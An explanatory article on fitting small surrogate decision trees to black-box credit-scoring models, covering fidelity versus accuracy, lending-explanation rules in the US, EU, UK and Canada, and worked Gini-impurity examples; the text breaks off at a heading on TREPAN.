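# Explaining Black-Box Credit Models with Small Decision Trees

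## What does it mean to explain a credit model with a decision tree?

Lenders use credit models to estimate how likely an applicant is to fail to repay a loan. Some of these are black-box models, meaning that anyone with access can observe their outputs, but their inner workings are too complicated for anyone to follow, including the people who built them. One way to explain such a model is to train a much simpler one, a small decision tree, to copy its outputs, and then read the tree. Researchers call the copy a surrogate tree. Surrogate trees are one kind of post-hoc explanation, which analysts produce by a separate method once a model exists.

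### From an application to a decision

An invented applicant wants to borrow £10,000. The application form and credit file show an income of £30,000, other debts of £12,000, one missed payment in the past year and six years of credit history. A credit model uses these facts, usually with many others, to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fall seriously behind on repayments within a set period. A credit score expresses the same estimate on another scale, with higher numbers for safer borrowers.

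To turn a predicted probability of default into a decision, the lender needs a cut-off. Suppose the lender earns £600 if the borrower repays and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending breaks even at the probability p where 600 × (1 − p) = 6,000 × p, which gives p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The lender approves applicants below that figure and refuses those above it. Lenders also move the cut-off for other reasons, such as how much they want to lend that year. Explaining why the model produced a number is therefore different from explaining why the bank refused an applicant, since the refusal depends partly on a cut-off that the lender set outside the model.

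### Models people can read, and models they can't

The traditional credit model is the scorecard. It usually starts as a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about the applicant by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The lender then rescales the weights into points. In the made-up scorecard below, a score of 600 means that twenty borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and every extra 20 points doubles those odds.

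| Item | The applicant's band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 480 |
| Income | £25,000 to £35,000 | 32 |
| Debts as a share of income | 30% to 45% | 18 |
| Missed payments in the past year | One | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 5 to 10 years | 30 |
| Total | | 572 |

A total of 572 means odds of about 7.6 to 1, or a default probability of 11.7%. The 9.1% cut-off is at 580 points, so the applicant misses it by eight. If this card awards 45 points for a clean payment record, the total without the missed payment would be 605 and the lender would approve. Anyone can check each of these steps by hand.

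That simplicity makes the card rigid. A missed payment lowers the score by 33 points, whatever the applicant's income or debts. A neural network doesn't have this restriction. It passes the applicant's facts through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function (replacing negative sums with zero, for example) and passes the output to the next layer. The last unit outputs the probability of default. Even a modest network with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,569 adjustable numbers.

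The lender can print out every number in the model, so nothing is secret. But no single number shows that a missed payment lowers the score by 33 points, because the effect of a missed payment depends on everything else in the file. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call it impossible to attribute a deep network's output conclusively to combinations of its inputs.

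Boosted trees are unreadable for a different reason, which is that there are so many of them. An algorithm fits one small decision tree, fits another to the errors that remain, and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. The model's output is the sum over all the trees. A person can read any one tree, but 500 trees with eight end points each have 4,000 end points, and every applicant lands in 500 of them. Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, use the word "simulatability" for whether a human can work through a model's reasoning unaided, and a boosted model of this size fails that test. Gradient boosting, the usual name for the technique, made up 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), far more than any other type of model. The Bank ran the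 survey of 118 firms jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority.

### How to read a tree

A single decision tree is a chart of tests. The reader starts at the top, answers the first question about the applicant, follows the matching branch to the next question, and stops at an end point, called a leaf, which holds the output. An invented example with four leaves:

```
Any missed payment in the past year?
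├─ Yes: are debts above 35% of income?
│       ├─ Yes: 14% probability of default
│       └─ No:   8% probability of default
└─ No:  is income below £20,000?
        ├─ Yes: 10% probability of default
        └─ No:   3% probability of default
```

The applicant above has one missed payment and debts at 40% of income, and so ends at the 14% leaf, on the wrong side of the cut-off. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf amounts to an if-then rule (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). This tree consists of four such rules, and the one for this applicant is that if an applicant missed a payment and has debts above 35% of income, the tree gives 14%.

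Applicants who reach the same leaf get the same output, so this tree can produce only four different numbers. A neural network can produce a slightly different probability for nearly every applicant. Some mismatch between a small tree and the network it copies is therefore inevitable, and the practical question is how large it is.

### Where the 14% comes from

Someone could have made the same decision tree chart in three quite different ways, and the chart doesn't show which one they used. People often confuse the three.

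If a lender trained the tree on real defaults, 14% is the share of past borrowers in that leaf who failed to repay. Such a tree is itself a credit model, an alternative to the scorecard and the network. It may be a good one, but it contains no information about any network. A lender who scores applicants with a network but shows a customer this tree has explained a model it did not use to score them.

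To build a surrogate tree, an analyst instead runs a large set of real or generated applicants through the network, records the probability it gives each one, and trains the tree to predict those probabilities. The 14% is now the average of the network's outputs for the cases in that leaf. Repayment records affect the tree only through the network, which was trained on them earlier. Suppose the network's output for the applicant is 11%. The tree and the network then give different probabilities, but both lead to a refusal. For someone else in the same leaf, the network's output might be 8%, which leads to a loan, while the tree's 14% leads to a refusal.

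The analyst can also build a tree to explain a single decision. The training cases are then all close to one applicant, with incomes a little above and below £30,000, debts a little above and below £12,000, and so on. The network labels these cases, and the resulting tree describes how the network behaves for similar applicants. A popular technique called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works in much the same way, fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of one case. Such a tree might show that debt is the deciding factor for this applicant, but be badly wrong about people who earn £90,000.

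A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all applicants, and a local explanation describes a single decision. In most of the literature on surrogate trees, the tree is a global explanation, although a reader can always trace one applicant's path through it and treat the path as a local explanation. This local use needs justifying, because the path explains only the tree's output, and the network may have reached a similar number by other means.

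Because the trees serve different purposes, they need different tests. Accuracy measures how well a model predicts what happened, such as who defaulted. Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's on a stated set of cases. Guidotti and colleagues observe that analysts can calculate both the same way, using the black box's outputs in place of the true outcomes for fidelity.

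A tree with high fidelity to a network can be more or less accurate than the network. Suppose both predict whether each of 100 borrowers will repay or default. The network is right about 80 of them, and the tree agrees with the network on 90. The tree could then be right about anywhere from 70 borrowers, if the network was right in all ten disagreements, to 90, if the network was wrong in all ten. Higher accuracy doesn't make a tree a better surrogate. If the network unfairly marks down people who have recently moved house, a faithful tree must do the same. A tree that left out this mistake would predict defaults better but hide what a reader most needed to find out. A claim that an explanatory tree is "90% accurate" therefore means very little unless it specifies whether the tree was compared with borrowers' real behaviour or the network's outputs.

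### What kind of explaining this is

Regulators and researchers do not agree on what "explain" covers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for how well a person can understand why a model produced an output, and "interpretability" for how well a person can understand its inner workings. They acknowledge that NIST, the US standards body, defines the two terms roughly the other way round. Van Der Burgt (2020), of the Dutch central bank, writes in *Explainable AI in banking* that people agree much more easily on the importance of explainable AI than on what it entails.

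By the Pérez-Cruz definitions, a surrogate tree can make a network more explainable but not more interpretable. Someone who has studied the tree knows roughly which applicants get high and low numbers, but nothing about the network's 5,569 weights. That may be enough for many purposes, and some in the industry no longer expect more. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports, as one outcome of the Bank's meetings with firms, that the traditional compliance emphasis on a model's inner workings is not tenable for complex AI. Guidotti and colleagues say an explanation should be "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". Adding leaves to a tree usually makes it a closer proxy for the network but harder to read.

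### Who reads the explanation

Four kinds of reader matter in lending, and the same tree will not suit them all.

The developer builds the model and wants to find and fix its faults. Guidotti and colleagues recall an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A credit model can also learn an accidental pattern in its training data, and if a test near the top of a surrogate tree makes no economic sense, that is a useful warning. The validator works inside the bank but independently of the developer, and has to judge whether the model is sound enough to use. The validator can check whether the tree's splits fit what credit officers know about borrowers and, if they don't, has to ask whether the network or the tree is wrong.

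The supervisor, an official at the central bank or another regulator, also wants the overall picture, and a good deal besides. According to Yeo and colleagues, regulators ask about the design process, the people accountable and how the firm put the model into use. They cite an investigation in which supervisors counted every type of information on offer as relevant while banks counted only some of it, a gap that tends to delay approval. A tree answers a small part of such an inquiry. (Why lenders owe these answers in the first place is a matter of law and bank supervision.)

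The applicant wants to know about one decision, as in Yeo and colleagues' example of a person who wants to know why their credit card application failed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that laypeople may be better served by a counterfactual than by anything technical. A counterfactual is a statement of the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as a higher income or a lower debt. In the invented tree, the 8% leaf begins at debts of 35% of income, so by the tree's splits the applicant need only pay off £1,500. But the lender scores with the network, so it would have to run the altered application through the network to find out whether the output would also drop below the cut-off.

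Both reviews match global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local explanations to customers. This is roughly right, but readers sometimes need the other kind. A validator who finds one bizarre refusal needs a local explanation of it, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the model treats other people.

### How common the method is

Surrogate trees are less widely used than the two most popular explainability methods, feature importance and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms using AI employed some explainability method. Feature importance, at 72%, ranks a model's inputs by how much they matter overall. SHAP, at 64%, divides a prediction among the inputs by considering all their possible combinations. Unlike a tree, neither method produces if-then rules with thresholds. More than half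 of the firms used three or more methods, so a firm could add a tree without replacing another method. The survey covered all kinds of AI, from fraud detection to cybersecurity, and the percentages do not show what firms use on credit models in particular.

The Bank of England published a newer edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% two years earlier, though the authorities caution that the two groups of firms differ. DIGIT's article does not break down explanation techniques. It does say that generative AI now makes up 56% of the systems firms report, which suggests that the 2024 ranking will soon be out of date as a picture of AI in finance generally. A tree of questions about income and debt would not suit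 a text generator, but it does suit models that turn a table of facts about a borrower into a single number, and credit scoring still works that way.

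## Why have lenders been asked to explain their scoring models?

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before any of them used neural networks to score applicants. Bank supervisors worry that a bank can lose a great deal of money by relying on a model it misunderstands. Discrimination law also requires lenders to treat groups of people fairly, and anyone checking whether they do may need to know which inputs affect a model's scores.

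A lender can meet one of these demands and fail another, though people often group them all under the word "explainability". A bank may understand its network quite well and still send refused applicants useless letters. It may also give every applicant a true reason and still turn down one ethnic group far more often than another, with no good business purpose. The demands also come from different texts, only some of which are law.

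### What a refused applicant can find out

The main US rules are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply with it. They apply to every creditor, bank or not. The Act bans discrimination against credit applicants, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons for "adverse action", which covers refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislators' hope that people would learn, for example, that they were turned down because they had recently changed jobs or already had too much debt. Congress also wanted to deter discrimination, since lenders who know they must give reasons have more reason not to discriminate. Applicants who see a reason that is plainly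 wrong can also get the mistake corrected.

Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. If an applicant scored 572 points when the cut-off was 580, a letter saying only that the score fell short would break the rule, because the regulation treats failure to reach a qualifying score as an insufficient reason. "One missed payment in the past year" could be sufficient, provided it was true. The official commentary requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored, and it forbids leaving out any principal factor, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of their car. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the duty is narrower than explaining the model.

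A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in a refusal to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them). Listing these factors doesn't satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA, because they are not necessarily the reasons for the lender's decision.

With a scorecard, a lender can find its reasons by looking at where the applicant lost points, but a neural network has no such points. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, addressed this problem in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. The agency concluded that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify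 any. It also concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

A footnote in that circular discusses post-hoc explanation methods, which include surrogate trees. The CFPB observed that these methods only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may not be possible with less interpretable models. A surrogate tree could meet this requirement only if it gave the right reasons for the particular applicant, which requires more than matching the model well on average.

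CFPB (2024), a second circular that the agency released in September 2023 and printed in the Federal Register the following April, concerned its sample refusal form. The form has a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders were tempted to tick the closest one. In the CFPB's view, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not do as the reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. "Purchasing history" would probably not be enough either for a customer whose credit limit was cut because of the type of shop they used. As an example of such a cut, the CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a card company, CompuCredit, had limited credit lines partly because customers shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

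CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal had a limited effect on the law, because the circulars were general statements of policy and the CFPB had specified that they imposed no legal requirements on outside parties. Nearly everything in them rested on the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary, which remain in effect. A lender still fails to comply if it ticks the nearest box when the true reason is something else.

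The CFPB has withdrawn its account of how the rules apply to black-box models, including the footnote on approximations, so a court would now have to work that out without it. The agency's retreat also makes federal enforcement on this point less likely, although state attorneys general and refused applicants can bring cases too.

### Fair treatment of groups

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but kept the duty to give reasons. It published the new rule on 22 April, and the rule took effect on 21 July. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists three subjects of the rule: disparate impact, the discouragement of would-be applicants, and special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. Disparate impact matters most for anyone who scores applicants with a model.

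ECOA forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and against people who receive public assistance or have exercised their consumer credit rights. For decades Regulation B also contained an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to. Suppose a network gives lower scores to people who have recently moved house, and members of one ethnic group move more often because more of them rent. The network has no data on ethnicity and the bank means no harm, but the bank still refuses that group more often. Under the effects test, the bank could be liable unless it had a sufficient business justification. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, but according to the CFPB's summary of the new rule on its page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, ECOA does not recognise liability under an effects test.

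The change affects how explanations can be used. An effects case starts with a count of approvals in each group, which doesn't require looking inside the model. An explanation becomes useful at the next step, when the lender has to justify whatever produced the gap. If only intent counts, what the model responds to matters chiefly as evidence that someone deliberately chose a stand-in for ethnicity. A surrogate tree with "recently moved" near the top would show that the model relies on that variable, but not whether anyone chose it for that purpose.

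Courts may yet reverse the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026. The Alliance argues that the rule raises the risk of harm from lenders' policies and algorithms. According to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. The blog's writers think the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, and that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second suit, filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers.

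The CFPB expects the rule to reduce lenders' compliance costs and legal exposure, but it gave the GAO's reviewers no figures and has acknowledged that it lacks the data to quantify either. It also accepted that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. States can set their own rules, and New Jersey has adopted one on disparate impact. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's objection that the state rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits. A lender working in several states may therefore still have to measure its model's effects on each group, whatever happens to the federal rule.

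### A bank's understanding of its own models

Bank supervisors have asked for explanations mainly to protect the bank. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, warned in 2001 that a black box that staff poorly understand gives no confidence in a bank's estimates of default. The warning concerned banks that use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold. If such a model underestimates defaults, the bank holds too little money to absorb its losses.

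In the United States, the central text for fifteen years was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter issued jointly in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In it, the regulators asked banks to manage "model risk", the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused models. The letter had no heading on explainability, but as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, much of what the regulators asked for presupposes some understanding of the model. For instance, business staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the outputs make no sense to them. The OCC was more explicit in a 2021 handbook for its examiners, which required someone to judge whether a model's level of explainability suited its use.

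On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a new letter, SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that they also rescinded the handbook booklet and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

The new letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mostly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models. The agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The letter excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are too new, but it covers other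 AI models, including neural networks that score loan applicants.

The agencies come closest to discussing explainability in one sentence on validation. A validator has to assess, among other things, whether a model is conceptually sound. The agencies write that for some models this may mean evaluating the theory behind them, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. In credit, a validator can check the reasoning behind a scorecard line by line, but nobody has a theory of why a network's 5,569 weights are what they are. The validator therefore has to study the network's behaviour or compare it with another model.

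A surrogate tree is well suited to the first job but poorly suited to benchmarking, which needs an independently built model, because a tree that copies the network will copy its mistakes. The agencies don't mention trees or any other particular technique. A surrogate tree may itself count as a model under SR 26-2, which defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and excludes rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. A finished tree looks like a set of rules, but an algorithm derived those rules statistically from the network's outputs, so a cautious bank would probably validate the tree as well.

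Many lenders buy their models, and a vendor may keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still expect a bank to understand the vendor's model, including its design and performance, and to monitor its results. Methods that need only a model's outputs are attractive because the bank can apply them without the vendor's cooperation. Some other supervisors are stricter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, whose standards treat a bought model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

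In November 2026 the OCC added a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, which OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework covers credit decisions among other uses. The framework lists explainability as one of several factors a bank could consider when rating a system's risk, along with how serious the decision is and whether the bank can reverse it. It creates no enforceable requirements. The OCC also says that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

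Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticized the framework within weeks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Phillip Basil, one of the group's directors, added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

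The criticisms vary in strength. Basil has a point about consistency. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, examiners do not treat AI as a distinct category and banks do not need a separate AI "risk appetite" (the amount of risk a board is willing to accept), yet elsewhere the summary says boards may establish one. The complaint about boards seems overstated, since the framework does suggest roles for them, though only as things they "may" do. ECOA already forbids refusals without a clear reason, but the framework sets no firm expectation for how a bank should show an examiner that the reasons in its letters are accurate.

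### Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

European Union law relies more on rights that the applicant has to invoke. Three texts matter for credit scoring.

| EU text | What the applicant or the public gets | Which decisions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 15 and 22 | On request, meaningful information about the logic involved | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
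| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | On request, a clear explanation, a chance to respond and a human review | Most consumer loans up to €100,000, excluding mortgages, where the lender's assessment uses automated processing of personal data | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act, high-risk class | Checks on data for bias, documentation, human oversight, and an explanation of the system's role in a decision | AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, excluding fraud detection | 2 August 2026 in the Act as first passed |

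All three are legislation, unlike the American supervisory letters. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, and lawmakers took up the proposal in 2026. A lender therefore needs to check the amended timetable before relying on the start date in the original Act.

The EU Court of Justice helped clarify the vague phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the company had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles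 the company had actually applied to her data to reach it.

The Court ruled out a complex formula as an explanation, since an ordinary person can't make sense of one. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is close to the counterfactual described earlier. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

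The European duty requires more than the American one in one respect, because a US lender need not describe how a factor counted against the applicant. But it covers fewer decisions. The data protection right applies only to fully automated decisions, whereas a US lender must send reasons even if a loan officer made the decision by hand. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023), narrowed that gap by holding that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Both systems require reasons that reflect what the scorer actually did, so a surrogate tree that produced a plausible reason by a different route from the network's would satisfy neither.

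The UK and Canada have focused on how banks manage their models. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, published principles for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. A model that is hard to explain counts as more complex under these principles, which raises its risk rating and the scrutiny it receives. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, went further in a 2023 draft, which expected validators to check that relevant stakeholders can understand a model. Its final guideline, published in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027. Both countries' documents are supervisory expectations and carry more force than SR 26-2 now does.

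### Whether strict rules shut out better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute (the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors), worry that explainability rules could do harm. Model risk guidelines require firms to rate their own models by risk, and complexity raises the rating. Riskier models then face more demanding checks, including on how well people understand them. The strictest explanation requirements therefore apply to the models that are hardest to explain. Read strictly, the rules would bar deep networks from important decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that if those networks do predict better, banks would then manage risk less well and customers would get worse service.

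Suppose, as an invented example of what might be at stake, that the lender from earlier makes 10,000 loans using a scorecard, and 400 borrowers default. The lender gains £600 on each repaid loan and loses £6,000 on each default. A network choosing the same number of borrowers would have had 350 defaults. Replacing a default with a repaid loan is worth £6,600 to the lender, so the network would have earned it £330,000 more, and 50 fewer people would have ended up with a debt they couldn't repay.

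The proposal would keep the rules. Developers would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under a variety of conditions. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better" but falls a little short on explainability, a supervisor could grant a waiver. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, keep people able to overrule it, and build in circuit breakers that automatically halt it in extreme conditions. For capital calculations, the paper suggests confining such models to certain kinds of lending, or setting a higher floor below which they can't push a bank's requirement.

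Consumer advocates focus on the applicants who are refused. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asked how a bank can "claim its processes are credible" if it can't explain why its model turned someone down. His group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to bring the October lawsuit, says in Rouzer's report that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms, as AI enters financial products. On this view, lenders owe applicants an explanation, and £330,000 of extra profit for the bank doesn't justify withholding it.

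The advocates could also argue that the safeguards might miss some errors. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay, but seldom whether those it refused would have, because it never lent to them. A network could therefore be wrong about some group of applicants for years without any sign of it in the performance figures, and the Institute's proposed tests of stability and of outputs over time might not catch it. A refused applicant who is given an accurate reason at least has a chance of noticing the error.

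The two sides are partly talking about different rules. The proposed waiver would apply to model risk guidelines, which are directed at banks, and would not exempt a US lender from ECOA or a European lender from the data protection regulation. A lender with a waiver would still owe applicants true reasons, and would have to get them from a model its supervisor had agreed was hard to explain. The case for a waiver also depends on the complex model performing better, since a bank whose scorecard does as well as the network doesn't need one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a contrary view from OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, that complex models do not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

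## How is a small tree fitted to a neural network?

The software that grows an ordinary decision tree can also grow a surrogate tree, using labels from the network instead of borrowers' repayment records. An algorithm builds the tree one question at a time. The analyst then trims it to a readable size and checks it on applicants whose data was not used to build it. The procedure does not use the network's weights, so it works just as well on a boosted model.

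### Which applicants, and which labels

The fitting sample is the set of cases from which the algorithm builds the tree. The network's training data is the obvious choice, but the sample can also include other applicants, because the network can label anyone. For example, applicants whom the lender turned down are hard to use in training a credit model, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid, but the network can still score them. They should be included because theirs are the refusals that most need explaining. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, makes a similar point about molecular biology, where researchers have far more DNA sequences than they have characterised. The uncharacterised sequences can't be used to train a network, but they can help to build a tree that copies it.

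The analyst also has to decide whether the tree should copy the network's decisions or its scores. Copying the decisions gives a simpler tree but loses information. With the cut-off at 9.1%, applicants scored at 9.0% and 9.2% get opposite labels, while applicants scored at 9.2% and 40% get the same one. A tree that copies decisions also goes out of date whenever the lender changes the cut-off.

Craven ran into the near-miss problem when fitting a tree to a network that controlled lifts. For each floor, the network estimated the value of stopping and the value of going on, and chose the action with the higher value. The tree gave a different answer from the network mostly where the two values were almost equal. Craven suggested adding a third label for such cases, and a lender could do the same by marking anyone within, say, half a point of the cut-off as borderline.

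### Choosing the questions

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and that the analyst has two facts about each.

| Missed payment in the past year | Debts | Applicants | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 500 | 25 |
| No | High | 200 | 60 |
| Yes | Low | 200 | 120 |
| Yes | High | 100 | 95 |

To pick the question that best separates refusals from approvals, the algorithm uses a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, gives the formula as the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over all labels, where pₖ is the share of the group with label k. With two labels, this is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of refusals. It equals the chance that two applicants picked at random from the group (with replacement) have different labels, so it is zero if everyone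 has the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split.

Before any question, p is 0.3 and the impurity is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The question about missed payments splits people into two groups. Of the 700 with no missed payments, the network refuses 85, or 12.1%, so the impurity is 0.213. Of the 300 with at least one, it refuses 215, or 71.7%, so the impurity is 0.406. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.7 × 0.213 + 0.3 × 0.406 = 0.271. The question about debt gives a weighted impurity of 0.380. The question about missed payments reduces the impurity far more, so the algorithm puts it at the top of the tree.

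The algorithm then starts again inside each group. Debt is the only fact left, so it supplies the next question on both sides:

```
Any missed payment in the past year?
├─ No:  are debts high?
│       ├─ No:  approve (network refuses 5%)
│       └─ Yes: approve (network refuses 30%)
└─ Yes: are debts high?
        ├─ No:  refuse (network refuses 60%)
        └─ Yes: refuse (network refuses 95%)
```

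Each leaf takes the majority decision of the cases in it, and the share of cases in that majority is the leaf's confidence. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out in *REASONX* that in a surrogate tree this confidence is the leaf's fidelity, the estimated chance that the black box would give the same output. In this tree it is 95% at two of the leaves but only 60% at the leaf for people with a missed payment and low debts.

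The debt questions lower the impurity from 0.271 to 0.237 but don't change any decisions. With or without them, the tree approves everyone with no missed payment, refuses everyone else, and agrees with the network on 830 of the 1,000. A question can lower Gini impurity by making the groups purer, even if the majority on both sides stays the same.

Real data also contain amounts, such as income, and the algorithm has to find a threshold for each. It sorts the applicants by income and tries the midpoints between neighbours. For example, incomes of £19,000 and £21,000 give a candidate threshold of £20,000. Craven cites a proof that, under a close relative of the Gini measure, the best threshold always lies between two neighbours with different labels, so the algorithm can skip midpoints between neighbours with the same label.

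If the labels are scores, the algorithm uses squared error instead. A group's error is the average of (y − ȳ)², where y is the network's output for one applicant and ȳ is the group's average. For example, if the network gives four applicants default probabilities of 3%, 5%, 12% and 16%, their average is 9% and the error is (36 + 16 + 9 + 49) / 4 = 27.5. A question that separates the first two from the last two gives two groups with errors of 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The leaves then output the group averages, 4% and 14%.

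Under squared error, the debt questions are useful. If the network's outputs in the four groups average 4%, 8%, 11% and 17%, the tree shows these four numbers, so the reader can see that high debts raise the network's estimate whether or not the applicant has missed a payment. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, mention another advantage of averages in connection with insurance, which is that each group's figure equals the average of its individual predictions. For a lender, the tree and the network therefore forecast the same total number of defaults in the fitting sample, although they may disagree about who defaults.

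### Stopping, pruning and testing

With twenty facts about each applicant instead of two, an algorithm can keep adding questions until every leaf contains a single label. The tree might then have hundreds of leaves, many with only a handful of applicants, and nobody could read it. The simplest remedy is to set limits in advance. The scikit-learn manual suggests starting with a maximum depth of three questions, which allows at most eight leaves, and a minimum of five cases per leaf. It also warns that each extra level doubles the number of cases needed to fill the tree.

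Alternatively, the analyst can grow an overly large tree and then prune it. Scikit-learn's pruning algorithm looks for the subtree with the lowest value of R + α × (number of leaves), where R is the subtree's total impurity and α is a penalty per leaf that the analyst sets. In the example, the four-leaf tree has an impurity of 0.237 and the two-leaf tree 0.271. With α = 0.01, the totals are 0.277 and 0.291, so the algorithm keeps the larger tree. With α = 0.02, they are 0.317 and 0.311, so it removes both debt questions.

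The usual argument for pruning is that a question that helps little by itself may make a later question very useful, and an algorithm that stops at the first unhelpful question never finds the later one. Pruning takes more computing time, but that hardly matters at this scale.

The last step is to test the tree on new cases. Craven measured fidelity on real examples that the tree-building algorithm had not used. A tree nearly always matches the network better on the cases used to build it than on new ones, so testing it on the fitting sample would overstate its fidelity. Real cases also occur in the proportions the lender will see. If the analyst has tried several tree sizes and kept the one that did best on some held-back applicants, those applicants have influenced the choice of tree, so the final test needs a separate set.

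### TREPAN

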